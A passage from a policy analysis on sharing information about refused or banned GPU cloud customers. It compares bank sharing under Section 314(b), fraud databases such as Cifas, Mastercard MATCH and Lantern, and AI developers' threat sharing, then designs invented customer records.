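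Reasons for joining would also differ. Providers had two reasons to join the IST consortium: better detection and a better chance of avoiding the CIP requirement. The second reason seems to have disappeared when the CIP rule stalled. The November 2026 rule gives large GPU data centers a newer reason to want each other's findings. Some might still prefer not to know what others have found. But officials can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so once a database existed, a data center that declined to consult it might be taking a legal risk.

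## How banks share suspicions under Section 314(b)

Most of the cloud proposals leave open what would protect a provider that shares a suspicion about a customer. Congress settled that question for US banks in 2001, in Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law passed after the September 11 attacks. Section 314(b) is a sharing gateway, a legal permission for firms to exchange information with each other. It includes a safe harbor, which protects firms that meet its conditions from specified kinds of liability. It does not set up a database. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury Department agency that deals with money laundering, administers the program.

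### The conditions for sharing

The working rules are in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, the government's online text of the regulation. Sharing under them works like this:

1. **Eligibility.** The firm must be a financial institution that US law requires to run an anti-money-laundering program. An association of such firms can also take part, provided that every member qualifies.
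2. **Registration.** The firm sends FinCEN a notice, which lasts one year and which the firm must then renew.
3. **Checking the other party.** Before sharing, the firm takes reasonable steps to confirm that the recipient has registered too, usually by looking it up on a list that FinCEN gives to participants.
4. **Sharing.** The firm may pass on information about people, companies or countries to identify activity that it suspects may involve money laundering or terrorism. Participation is voluntary, so a firm that receives a question does not have to answer it.
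5. **Use.** The recipient may use the information to identify and report money laundering or terrorist activity, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, and to meet its other anti-money-laundering duties. It may not use it for anything else.
6. **Security.** Both firms must have adequate procedures to keep the information secure and confidential.
7. **Reporting.** If the exchange leads a bank to suspect money laundering or terrorism, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. Banks file these reports in confidence and may not tell the customer.

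"Financial institution" is a broad term here. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020, since replaced) listed eleven kinds of eligible business, including casinos, insurers and jewel dealers. It also allowed a company that was not a financial institution, such as a compliance firm, to run an association of financial institutions.

Under the statute, which govinfo's *USA PATRIOT Act* (2023) reproduces with later amendments, a firm sharing within these rules "shall not be liable to any person" under federal law, state law or a contract. The protection covers the disclosure and any failure to tell the customer about it. It matters that contracts are included, because a bank's account agreement may promise confidentiality. The statute does not require the suspicion to be correct. It also has no explicit exception for malice, unlike the section of the same act that lets banks mention suspected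 wrongdoing in job references. Even so, a bank that shared out of spite would struggle to show that it was trying to identify money laundering.

A firm loses the protection of the safe harbor to the extent that it ignores the rules on registering, checking that the other firm is registered, or using and securing the information. Foreign law still applies. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) notes that the program is generally open only to institutions within the United States, and that passing information to a foreign affiliate is protected only if the affiliate qualifies. The safe harbor also covers only the disclosure, so it would not protect the second bank if a customer sued it for refusing an account.

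### An invented exchange

Suppose a company called Calder Imports opens an account at a bank in Ohio. Within two weeks it receives $412,000 from 31 people who have no obvious connection with it, and sends nearly all of the money abroad. The Ohio bank closes the account. A month later the company's director applies for an account at a bank in Texas and names the Ohio bank on the application.

An analyst at the Texas bank finds the Ohio bank on FinCEN's list and sends a secure message asking why the account closed. Her counterpart in Ohio confirms that the Texas bank has registered, then replies with the dates and amounts of the transfers, the identification number of the laptop the director used, and why his bank closed the account. He is not allowed to say whether the Ohio bank filed a SAR. The Texas bank asks the director for invoices that would explain the transfers, receives none and declines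 the account. If the director sues the Ohio bank for breach of confidentiality, the bank can rely on the safe harbor.

The director then applies to a bank in Florida and leaves both earlier banks off the form. The Florida bank has no reason to contact the banks in Ohio or Texas, and their exchange left no record that it could search. The Ohio bank could have warned a group of registered banks when it closed the account, but it was not required to.

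### When the government asks

Section 314(a) of the same act covers government requests, which banks must comply with. A law enforcement agency certifies that it has credible evidence linking named people or companies to terrorism or money laundering, and FinCEN sends the names to financial institutions. eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* ordinarily requires each institution to search its current accounts, accounts from the past twelve months and transactions from the past six months. FinCEN gives institutions two weeks to report matches and tells those that find none not to reply. A match is only a lead, and the law enforcement agency still needs a subpoena or other legal process to obtain the documents.

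FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects produced 64,259 positive responses in the fiscal year ending in September 2025, or about nine per subject. A few subjects with many accounts may have raised the average considerably, but it suggests that financial suspects commonly leave traces in several places. No comparable figure exists for cloud customers.

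Banks don't have to close or refuse an account because a name appears in one of these requests, although they may consider it in their decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Terrorist/Anti-Money Laundering Information-Sharing by Financial Institutions under FINCEN's Regulations* (2014) explains that institutions search each list once and need not watch for the same people afterwards. A bank may share what it knows about a named person with another bank under Section 314(b), but it must not reveal that FinCEN asked about that person.

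### The June 2026 fact sheet

Section 314(b) mentions money laundering and terrorism but not fraud, and many banks hesitated to share information about suspected fraudsters. On June 12, 2026, FinCEN issued a fact sheet confirming that they may. It reasoned that suspected fraud may involve money laundering, because the crimes that underlie laundering include mail fraud, wire fraud and bank fraud. A bank does not have to identify particular proceeds before sharing, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026).

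The fact sheet also clarified that banks may share information in real time, by phone, in writing or through an electronic platform. America's Credit Unions' *"Fraud" and the 314(b) Safe Harbor* lists the kinds of information that FinCEN named, including IP addresses, device identification numbers and decisions about opening or closing accounts. Cloud providers hold the same kinds of information about their customers. According to the OCC's *Notification* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, a bank may share even if it has no reason to think that the recipient deals with the customer. The Ohio bank could therefore warn the Texas bank before Calder Imports applied there. FinCEN had this kind of customer in mind, since it cited repeat offenders who move between institutions to avoid detection, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing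 Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*.

SARs remain confidential, so a bank may share the facts behind a report but not the report itself or anything that would reveal whether one exists. Banks that file a joint report may discuss it among themselves. The confidentiality rule is hard to apply in practice because a detailed account of suspicious transfers may lead another bank to guess that they were reported. The Congressional Research Service found in 2014 that federal courts had disagreed about what the confidentiality rules cover.

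### Relying on guidance

A fact sheet gives an agency's interpretation of a statute. Himamauli Das, a former acting director of FinCEN, told American Banker that it is not binding like a law or regulation, but he thought the reasoning gave banks much of the clarity they wanted. Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, was more cautious, saying in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that "the safe harbor has never been tested judicially". Nobody therefore knows whether a court would accept that it covers fraud. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, welcomed the fact sheet but asked Congress to establish clear protection.

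FinCEN's reading seems strongest for cases like Calder Imports, where stolen money has already passed through an account. It seems weaker for someone who applies with a forged passport and is refused, because there may be no proceeds to launder. FinCEN can reply that the applicant presumably wanted the account to launder money, and that the statute covers activities that "may" involve money laundering. A judge would have to decide, and FinCEN's opinion would carry less weight than it once might have, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The weaker case would matter most to cloud providers, since many of their flags arise at signup.

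Lawyers also disagree about how much the fact sheet changed. Morrison Foerster thought it significantly broadened the program, while Stipano found it largely consistent with FinCEN's earlier position. The 2020 version supports Stipano on the main point. It already listed fraud among the underlying crimes, allowed banks to share IP addresses and attempted transactions, and did not require them to identify specific proceeds. Many banks still hesitated to share information, which suggests that firms want explicit permission before they give a customer's details to a competitor.

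Supervisors also encourage banks to share information. On July 9, 2026, the OCC sent banks its bulletin, and the Federal Reserve passed the new guidance to the banks it supervises in *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026). McDermott notes that examiners might come to expect banks to use the program, even though it is formally voluntary.

### Use and results

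FinCEN counts the firms that register under Section 314(b) and the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that mention it. The number of SARs citing it rose from 14,997 in 2018 to 17,384 in 2020, according to FinCEN's *314(b) Infographic*. The number has risen much faster since then, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) and 2025 review.

| Fiscal year | Registered institutions | Institutions citing 314(b) in reports | Reports citing 314(b) | All suspicious activity reports |
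|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,790 | 1,300 | more than 26,400 | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | more than 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | more than 7,200 | more than 1,690 | more than 65,480 | 4.8 million |

Even after this growth, only about 1.4% of reports in 2025 mentioned the program, and fewer than a quarter of registered institutions filed such a report. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports mentioning the program rose by 36%, while the number of institutions filing them hardly changed. A limited group of banks seems to be using the program more heavily, and the rest may have registered mainly to be able to answer questions, or ask one if needed.

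These figures probably understate the amount of sharing. FinCEN encourages banks to mention Section 314(b) in their reports but does not require it, and an exchange that clears a customer may produce no report. In a review of reports from 2012 to 2016, FinCEN found that banks often used the program to learn where a customer's money came from, and an innocent answer would give them no reason to file a report.

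The counts are also of little use for judging results. FinCEN does not publish how many accounts banks refused because of a warning, how much fraud the warnings prevented, or how often they were wrong. Its annual law enforcement awards give only indirect evidence. Of the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated in 2025, 14 used Section 314(a), and the review gives no number for Section 314(b). A cloud provider deciding whether to join a similar scheme can conclude from the American record that firms will share under a safe harbor, but not that sharing stops bad customers from finding another bank.

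### Singapore, the European Union and the Netherlands

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, built the sharing platform COSMIC itself. The platform opened in April 2024 with six large banks and covers three risks among corporate customers: misuse of shell companies, abuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons programs. A bank may share information about a customer only when the customer's behavior shows enough red flags to cross a set threshold. It can ask another member for information, offer information without being asked, or, in the most serious cases, post an alert that every member can see.

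Because of its alerts, COSMIC is closer to a register of removed customers than Section 314(b) is. Had the Ohio, Texas and Florida banks belonged to such a system, the Florida bank could have found an alert about Calder Imports without knowing which bank to ask. Singapore's law protects members that share information with reasonable care and in good faith. Before ending a relationship, members should make their own assessment and give the customer a chance to explain, rather than closing the account automatically after an alert.

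Article 75 of the European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, due to apply from July 2027, allows banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties to form partnerships for sharing information. They must notify their supervisors, who check the arrangements before sharing can begin. Members may share information mainly about higher-risk customers and customers whose risk they cannot judge without more information. A member must assess the information it receives before making a decision that affects the customer.

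The Dutch experience shows why the restriction to higher-risk customers matters. In 2020, five banks, including ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to analyze their business customers' payments together. The banks replaced names with codes and looked for patterns across banks, such as money that moved through several accounts and returned to its owner, so TMNL examined the payments of many companies that nobody suspected. The Dutch data protection authority strongly criticized a bill that would have expanded joint monitoring, and Article 75 then left little room for pooling ordinary customers' payments. The banks began winding TMNL down in 2024.

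TMNL could detect a scheme before any one bank became suspicious, while COSMIC and Article 75 mostly depend on a member noticing something first. Cloud providers would face the same choice between comparing complete customer lists and sharing only flagged cases.

### What carries over to cloud providers

Section 314(b) does not protect cloud providers, because US law does not require them to run anti-money-laundering programs. An association of banks that admitted a cloud provider would lose its eligibility. Some technology groups own licensed payment companies that could register, but the limits on using shared information would probably stop those companies from passing it to the cloud business.

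Computer hacking and violations of the export rules that cover advanced chips are both among the underlying crimes for money laundering. Two banks that suspect a company of laundering the profits of chip smuggling may therefore share information under the safe harbor, but it does not protect two data centers that rent chips to the same company. Many of these data centers are also outside the United States, where a US law modeled on Section 314(b) would give them little protection against local law.

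A safe harbor for cloud providers would need an act of Congress, and the bank version relies on a system of oversight that cloud providers lack. Banks must already identify customers, train staff and submit their anti-money-laundering programs to independent audits, and supervisors examine them. FinCEN also keeps a list of institutions that may share customer information, which banks use to check each other. These safeguards give the recipient of a warning some reason to trust its source, although even a well-run bank can be wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires due diligence from large GPU data centers, but it keeps no such list and has no equivalent of the bank examiners to review their screening routinely.

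A gateway would also work better for checking some cloud customers than others. A sales team suspicious of an applicant seeking thousands of advanced chips could contact most of the few alternative suppliers within a day. Someone who opens a small account with a stolen card might have used any of hundreds of providers, and no fraud team could ask them all before approving the account. For these accounts, providers would need a shared database that their software could search at signup.

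## How fraud databases run by member companies work

Companies in several industries already run databases that their software can search at signup. Two of these, Cifas and Mastercard's MATCH, have detailed published rules. Cifas holds fraud cases from British companies, and MATCH lists merchants that have lost their card-processing accounts. The two differ in how sure a member must be before it files a report and in whether a company can choose not to take part.

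### Cifas

Cifas is a not-for-profit body with nearly 800 members, including banks, retailers, insurers and phone companies. Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, a company that wants to search the database must also file its own cases. A case must meet all four parts of a standard of proof:

1. The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime.
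2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The conduct fits one of the database's case types.
4. The member rejected an application, or withdrew or terminated a product, because of the fraud. There are exceptions for members that have to provide the product anyway and for people who have already received its full benefit.

Once a case meets the standard, the member must report everyone involved who meets it, including valued clients.

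Members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026. The definitions in the table follow the latter.

| Case type | Meaning | Cases in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity fraud | Someone steals and uses another person's details | more than 242,000 | −3% |
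| Misuse of facility | A genuine customer misuses an account, for example to move stolen money | more than 106,000 | +43% |
| Facility takeover | Someone hijacks another person's existing account | more than 78,000 | +6% |
| False application | A genuine applicant lies or omits key details | no separate figure | no separate figure |

The first three types add up to about 426,000, which leaves roughly 18,000 for false applications and anything else. Identity fraud and takeovers make up almost three quarters of all cases, so most cases have a victim whose details a criminal used. Members also record these victims, to protect them, and clearly mark them as innocent. A match may therefore mean that someone has impersonated the applicant.

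An entry shows which member filed it, when and why, and Cifas keeps it for six years from the filing date. Cifas' *Information for Consumers* says that a member must not simply reject an applicant because of a match, but must investigate further and confirm that the details on the application are correct. However, the privacy notices Cifas publishes for its members allow a member to decide automatically that someone poses a fraud risk, if it has told applicants that it uses automated decisions. It is unclear how often software makes the final decision.

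According to Cifas, members can submit weaker suspicions that fall outside the filing criteria to a separate Intelligence Service, but they must use the main database if they have enough evidence for it. Cifas analyzes the submissions and may send a confidential report to members that have signed up for the service. Members may investigate based on a report but may not cite it as the reason for refusing anyone. Cifas normally keeps this data for up to 18 months.

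Cifas says its members prevented £2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2025, or about £5,400 for each case filed. According to Cifas, the figure comes from its members, and there is no known published method for calculating it. Members might count the full value of every loan they refused, including loans they would have refused without the database. The total also covers all of Cifas' products and services, not just the database.

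Cifas' *Five Year Strategy 2025-30* puts the 2024 savings at £2.1 billion, or £196 for every £1 that members spent on subscriptions. For 2023, Cifas reported savings of £1.8 billion and the same £196 ratio. Both ratios can be right only if subscription income also rose by about a sixth, which is possible, but Cifas may have reused the older ratio. Hundreds of companies pay to belong, so the database probably saves its members a good deal of money, but the published figures are a poor guide to how much.

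### Mastercard's MATCH list

A shop that takes cards needs an account with an acquirer, a bank or similar company that processes card payments for merchants. If the acquirer ends the relationship for a serious reason, it must add the shop to MATCH (Mastercard Alert To Control High-risk Merchants). Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025) sets out the rules for the current version, MATCH Pro.

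Companies join Cifas by choice, but every acquirer with active Mastercard merchants must use MATCH. The acquirer has to search the list before it signs a merchant, and has five calendar days to file after deciding to terminate one. To list a merchant, it needs only "reason to believe" that one of eleven conditions exists, a lower standard than the clear and rigorous evidence Cifas requires. The duty to file also applies when the merchant gives notice first, so a merchant cannot avoid a listing by leaving early.

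Each condition has a reason code. Some have numerical thresholds, such as fraud worth at least 8% of sales or disputed payments above 1.5% of transactions, with minimum amounts for both. Others cover illegal transactions, identity theft, poor data security and breaches of Mastercard's rules. One covers insolvency, which can happen without dishonesty. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reports that inconsistent interpretation and slow responses had made the older version less useful, and that MATCH Pro clarified the codes and set deadlines for replies.

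Entries last five years. Mastercard may remove one earlier if the acquirer filed it by mistake, or if a merchant listed for poor data security has fixed the problem. A merchant listed for insolvency stays on the list for the full five years, even if it recovers.

MATCH looks for exact and similar-sounding names and compares addresses, phone numbers, tax numbers and the details of up to five owners per merchant, so a new company with the same owner as a listed merchant should produce a match. The system also stores searches for 365 days. If an acquirer looks up a merchant in March and another acquirer lists it in June, the first receives an alert. In a cloud database, such alerts would partly solve the problem of an applicant who approaches ten providers on the same morning. Once one provider filed a report, the others would be alerted, although some might have opened an account by then.

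An acquirer may still sign a listed merchant after confirming that the entry concerns the same business. The acquirer that filed the entry must give its identification number and the reason code to the merchant or to another acquirer that asks. Acquirers generally bear the loss when a merchant cannot repay its customers, so many are probably reluctant to accept listed merchants.

Mastercard can penalize acquirers that fail to search the list or report merchants to it. An acquirer that left a bad merchant off the list may also lose a dispute brought by the next acquirer to sign that merchant. The rules include neither the number of listed merchants nor an estimate of the losses avoided.

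### Lantern

Cifas and MATCH protect their members from losing money, while Lantern deals with harm to other people. The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, launched Lantern in 2023. Lantern's members share "signals" about child sexual abuse: web addresses, digital fingerprints of images, keywords and account details. According to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, 31 companies had enrolled by the end of 2025, three of them financial institutions.

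Members shared 983,602 signals through Lantern that year. Only 6,941 of them, or 0.7%, contained account information. Most of the rest were web addresses and image fingerprints, so Lantern is mainly a database of harmful material rather than people.

Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts in 2025 because of Lantern signals, down from 100,000 in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual Report 2024* for the earlier figure. Over the same period, the number of actively engaged companies rose from 12 to 23. The account totals come from voluntary reports, which 26 companies made for 2025, and exclude action by the company that shared the signal. The Tech Coalition treats the totals as a minimum and warns that they change when companies track results differently. It also acknowledges a decline in account signals and wants members to share more recent ones. The fall in reported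 actions could therefore reflect less useful signals, less complete reporting or both.

Staff must review a signal by hand before sharing it through Lantern. Lantern does not allow automatic enforcement. Recipients must investigate the signal themselves and may act only if they find a violation of their own policies. In one case, the payments company Block used Meta's signals about a suspected abuse network to find 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service. The payments would have been hard to recognize as abuse without Meta's information.

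Lantern also has a working group on the hosting of abuse material, and its members include cloud hosting services. Cloud companies can therefore share warnings with competitors when they agree on what they are looking for. Almost every company bans child abuse material, and the law defines it, but there is much less agreement about which GPU customers are dangerous.

### What AI developers share

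AI developers have their own private channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in AI models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. Information about threats can include "potential threat actors", so the agreement apparently allows members to identify abusers. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, which includes building profiles of attackers and improving their detection of misuse.

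In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The Forum has not said publicly how many abusive accounts its members have reported to each other, or whether they exchange account details. There is also no public sign of a register that members search before accepting a customer.

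The clearest case of cooperation against abusive customers concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers distill their own models, but their terms forbid competitors to do so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, and called for coordinated action across the industry. In April, Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts.

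In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommended going further and comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that resell access to several models. The agencies found that the Chinese companies deliberately spread their requests over many providers and switched routes automatically when one blocked them. This is stronger evidence that blocked customers move to other providers than any so far for GPU rentals, although it concerns access to finished models. It also suggests that a list of names would catch few of these companies, because they work through fraudulent accounts and gray-market proxies. Other members would need technical traces such as shared payment details or patterns of requests.

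Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest general clouds, are members of the Forum. They already have a legal agreement and a secure system for exchanging warnings, but the agreement covers threats to AI models, not customers who rent chips. CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale are not members, and the Forum plans to extend sharing first to other leading AI developers.

### Which cloud refusals would qualify

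The applicant that denied having a parent company in Shenzhen would fit the Cifas standard fairly well. It lied on an application, the provider has the corporate records to prove it, and the provider refused the account for that reason. However, a lie told to evade an export rule may not count as fraud or financial crime, so a cloud scheme would need its own list of findings. An applicant that disclosed the same parent and was refused under the export rules would not qualify, because it deceived nobody. An applicant with only a bad risk score against it would not qualify either.

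Such a standard would keep many refusals out of the database. In the earlier calculation, every refusal created an entry, and 33% of bad applicants were accepted by at least one provider. If only half of refusals met the standard, that figure would rise to about 44%. If one in five did, it would be about 61%, still well below the 89% without a database. A strict standard leaves much of the benefit intact because each new application gives a provider another chance to make a finding. But this assumes that findings are independent, and if one provider cannot prove a lie, the next may well be unable to prove it either.

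Entries in a cloud database would also need to expire after different lengths of time. Six years may be right for a proven lie, but an internet address used in an attack may belong to someone else within weeks, and a company's ownership can change in a day. MATCH removes a listing for poor data security once the merchant has fixed the problem, and a cloud database could do the same when a company proves that it has new owners.

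### Investigating a match

The Cifas rule that members should investigate a match suits large GPU orders. The entry gives the sales team a fact to check, such as an undisclosed parent company, and the order is large enough to justify an afternoon searching corporate registers. If the MATCH rule on disclosing the source of an entry also applied, the team could ask the provider that filed it about the case.

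Lantern's rule would work badly for GPU providers. A social network can check a suspect's account for violations, but a GPU provider ordinarily does not see what its customers run, and a new applicant has not run anything yet. If a provider had to find its own violation before acting, it would accept most flagged applicants.

A provider will not spend an hour investigating someone who wants $20 worth of computing, so it will be tempted to let software refuse every applicant who matches an entry in the database. Keeping the applicant's GPU quota at zero until they answer a few questions would be fairer than automatic refusal and cheaper than an investigation. Lantern admits only companies with trained staff who can investigate signals by hand. A similar rule for a compute database might exclude some small GPU providers, which are probably among the places a refused customer would try next.

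### Reasons to file

Reciprocity works at Cifas because the same criminals could target any member. A bank that files a case may save another bank money, and it can expect other members' filings to help it later. Cloud providers have a similar interest in catching people who pay with stolen cards, but much less interest in catching a customer that hides its owners and pays on time. The provider earns money from that customer, and the harm may come years later in another country and never be traced to the rented chips.

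The November 2026 export rule gives large data centers a reason to search a shared database but little reason to add to it. Filing a refusal mostly helps competitors, and filing a ban might also draw attention to the provider having supplied a forbidden customer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to reporting duties. Members could be most inclined to withhold bans, which usually rest on the best evidence.

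Sharing through Lantern is voluntary, and only 15 of its 31 companies shared signals in 2025. Mastercard can require acquirers to share information, because they must follow its rules to handle Mastercard payments. In the GPU cloud market, Nvidia probably comes closest to having this power, since it controls the supply of chips and reportedly already demands customer lists from neoclouds.

A cloud scheme would also find it hard to show members that it was useful. Its operators could estimate the losses it prevented from card fraud, but not those it prevented when a weapons program went elsewhere. It would be more practical to use Lantern's measure, which is the number of accounts that members refused or closed after a match and had not already caught on their own.

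### Checking the members

Cifas members must be able to produce the evidence behind each case, and they go through a compliance process. The UK's data protection regulator audited Cifas itself in 2014, according to Cifas' *National Fraud Database Legitimate Interests Assessment*. Lantern requires yearly training and a compliance review, which 30 of its 31 companies completed in 2025. The other joined in late December.

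These checks can find unsupported entries and careless handling of data, and cloud providers could adopt them with little change. Missing entries are harder to find. In Mastercard's system, the next acquirer has a reason to complain if it loses money on a merchant that should have been on the list. A GPU provider that unknowingly accepts a customer another provider has banned may never notice anything wrong. Auditors would have to compare a sample of each member's refusals and closed accounts with the entries it filed. They could do that only if providers recorded each refusal and the reason for it, as Egan and Heim proposed.

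## What a shared record on a GPU customer would contain

GPU providers have no standard form for recording a customer they refused or banned. A useful form would let another company distinguish what the first provider found out from what it only suspected. Three invented customers, one for each kind of flag, show the difference.

### Three invented customers

**Record R (rejected).** Tarnwick Vision, a start-up, applies online for eight GPUs. It is registered in Estonia, gives a payment card from a Canadian bank and connects from Lisbon. The provider's software assigns these mismatches a high risk score and refuses the account without any employee looking at the application.

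The provider has established only that Tarnwick's details pointed to three countries. It has inferred that the card was stolen or the company was a front. But Estonia lets foreigners register companies online, so a Canadian founder spending a month in Portugal would produce the same mismatch. Another provider would be justified in asking Tarnwick for registration papers or a small advance payment, but not in concluding that Tarnwick had attempted fraud. That provider's own software would probably detect the mismatch anyway, so Record R would add little.

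**Record S.** Quillmere Lab, a university research group, rents 16 GPUs. Within three weeks it asks for 200, then 1,000, then 2,000. The head of the lab says the work is "protein modeling" and does not answer when asked who is paying. The provider refuses the increase, leaves the existing account open and marks the lab as suspicious.

The requests and the unanswered question are known facts. The provider could also check how the lab uses its 16 GPUs. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell whether a customer is training a model, and can measure how much computing it uses, from data they mostly already have. If the 16 GPUs had sat idle, a request for 2,000 would look stranger. But a provider cannot identify the training data without access to the customer's code and files. The provider is only inferring that someone else wants the chips, and the lab may have a new grant with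 confidential terms. Another provider should find out who will pay for and use a large order, but it would have no reason to refuse a small one.

**Record B (banned).** Ostrel Data, a small company, rents four machines. A hospital and a software firm complain of break-ins to their networks from those machines. The provider's traffic records match both victims' logs. Only the laptop used to open the account logged in during the attacks, so the account was probably not hijacked. The provider terminates the account.

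The malicious use is established, but not who was behind it. Ostrel's registered director may have lent someone their name or had their identity stolen. Working out who ordered the attacks would be even harder because, as Kelly and Saade warn, government hackers sometimes use criminals' tools or imitate another country's methods. Another provider could properly refuse Ostrel, or an applicant using the same laptop, without repeating the investigation. If the director applied on behalf of a different company, the provider should investigate before deciding.

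### Fields and evidence grades

| Field | R: Tarnwick Vision | S: Quillmere Lab | B: Ostrel Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Company number, email, phone, card, device | Lab, account email | Company number, email, card, laptop, login addresses |
| Owners | Founder, unchecked | University; source of funds unknown | Registered director, role unconfirmed |
| Reason code | Details do not agree | Large request, unexplained | Attack from account |
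| Evidence grade | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Date filed | September 14, 2026 | October 2, 2026 | October 20, 2026 |
| Expiry | December 13, 2026 | April 2, 2027 | October 20, 2029; login addresses after 30 days |
| Filing provider | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Provider 3 |

On this invented scale, grade 1 means that only software judged the case, grade 2 means that staff reviewed it and left a question open, and grade 3 means that staff confirmed a finding and kept the evidence. The grade measures the strength of the evidence, not how dangerous the customer is. If Quillmere were a front for a weapons program, it would be far more dangerous than Ostrel, even though the evidence against it is weaker. A single risk score would not separate the two.

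An engineer at the payments technology company G+D Netcetera proposed a similar record for banks and online shops in *Föderierter Signalaustausch* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026). Each fraud signal would include its type, reliability, source, time and period of validity. Members that needed more detail would contact each other directly.

Reason codes only work if members use them in the same way. The US payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what it means, according to PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026). The financial standards body X9 has set up a forum to address this. Kelly and Saade suggest that cloud providers could borrow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques. ATT&CK would describe Ostrel's attacks well, but it was not designed for cases like a lab that won't name its funder, so providers would have to write codes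 for such cases themselves.

A record should also show whether the provider that filed it relied on its own evidence. Suppose one provider refuses a customer because of a software score and files a record. A second provider refuses the same customer because of that record, then files its own. A third provider would see two refusals, though both rest on the same score. Members could avoid this by filing only what they found themselves.

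### Which identifiers last

An identifier is more useful if it is expensive to replace. A new email address or a connection through another country takes minutes and costs almost nothing, and a new phone number costs a few dollars. A laptop costs more, but software can disguise one device as another. Payment details vary, since a bank must check the holder of an ordinary account but a criminal can buy stolen card numbers cheaply. Kelly and Saade's best practices would bar prepaid cards and cryptocurrency unless the payment went through an accredited platform with its own know-your-customer duties, which would also make payment details more useful for matching.

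In many countries a new company takes only days to register, so a company number is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who own and control the company are harder to replace than its number, but harder to identify. IST warned in its 2024 letter that checks on foreign customers might lead attackers to recruit Americans as front customers, or to invent American identities backed by a US internet address. Faked documents, voices and video also make identity checks less reliable.

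Some identifiers last for years but are shared by many people. Quillmere's university may send thousands of users' traffic through a few internet addresses, so a record containing those addresses would produce false matches. A record naming the whole university would also put unrelated departments under suspicion.

### Customers behind resellers

If Ostrel had rented through a reseller, no single company would have had all the facts in Record B. The provider that owned the machines would have seen the attack traffic. The reseller would have had Ostrel's name, email address and card, but resellers typically cannot see what their customers do. The provider could have filed a record only on the reseller, which would have flagged an honest business and all its customers.

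To file a useful record, the provider would have to tell the reseller which machines were involved, and the reseller would have to supply the customer's identifiers. If there were several layers of resellers, the request would pass through each one, and any of them could ignore it. Kelly and Saade recommend that providers notify resellers of abuse and hold them accountable for repeated cases. They also suggest that a provider run anti-abuse or identity checks on its resellers' behalf, which would bring together information about the customer's identity and behavior.

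### Four ways to share

| Design | What leaves the filing provider | What the next provider learns about Ostrel |
|---|---|---|
| Central register | The whole record | The record, when its software searches |
| Direct queries | An answer to a question | Whatever the filing provider will disclose, if asked |
| Matching scrambled identifiers | Codes or encrypted data | That an identifier matches |
| Federated learning | Changes to a shared model | A risk score, but not the ban |

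A central register is the fastest design and the easiest to build into signup software, but its operator would hold every member's flags and could see which customers each provider looked up. Direct queries between providers avoid a central store, but the provider that filed a flag learns where its former customer is applying.

Direct queries can be faster through software than by phone. In a trial by Swift (2025), the bank-owned payment messaging network, institutions used privacy-protecting technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. Swift's announcement gave no accuracy figure.

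The designs can also be combined, as in the G+D Netcetera proposal, where each member keeps its raw data on its own system and sends scrambled identifiers to a central hub. The hub matches the identifiers and stores the signals until they expire. The design is untested, but this combination seems to suit GPU providers best, because signup software needs the hub's speed and a sales team needs the evidence behind a match.

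### How to reverse a hash

The simplest way to scramble an identifier, such as a phone number, is to hash it. A hash function turns any input into a code of fixed length, and the same input always produces the same code, so two providers can compare codes without exchanging phone numbers. In an example from staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, the fictional number 123-456-7890 becomes 2813448ce6316cb70b38fa29c8c64130.

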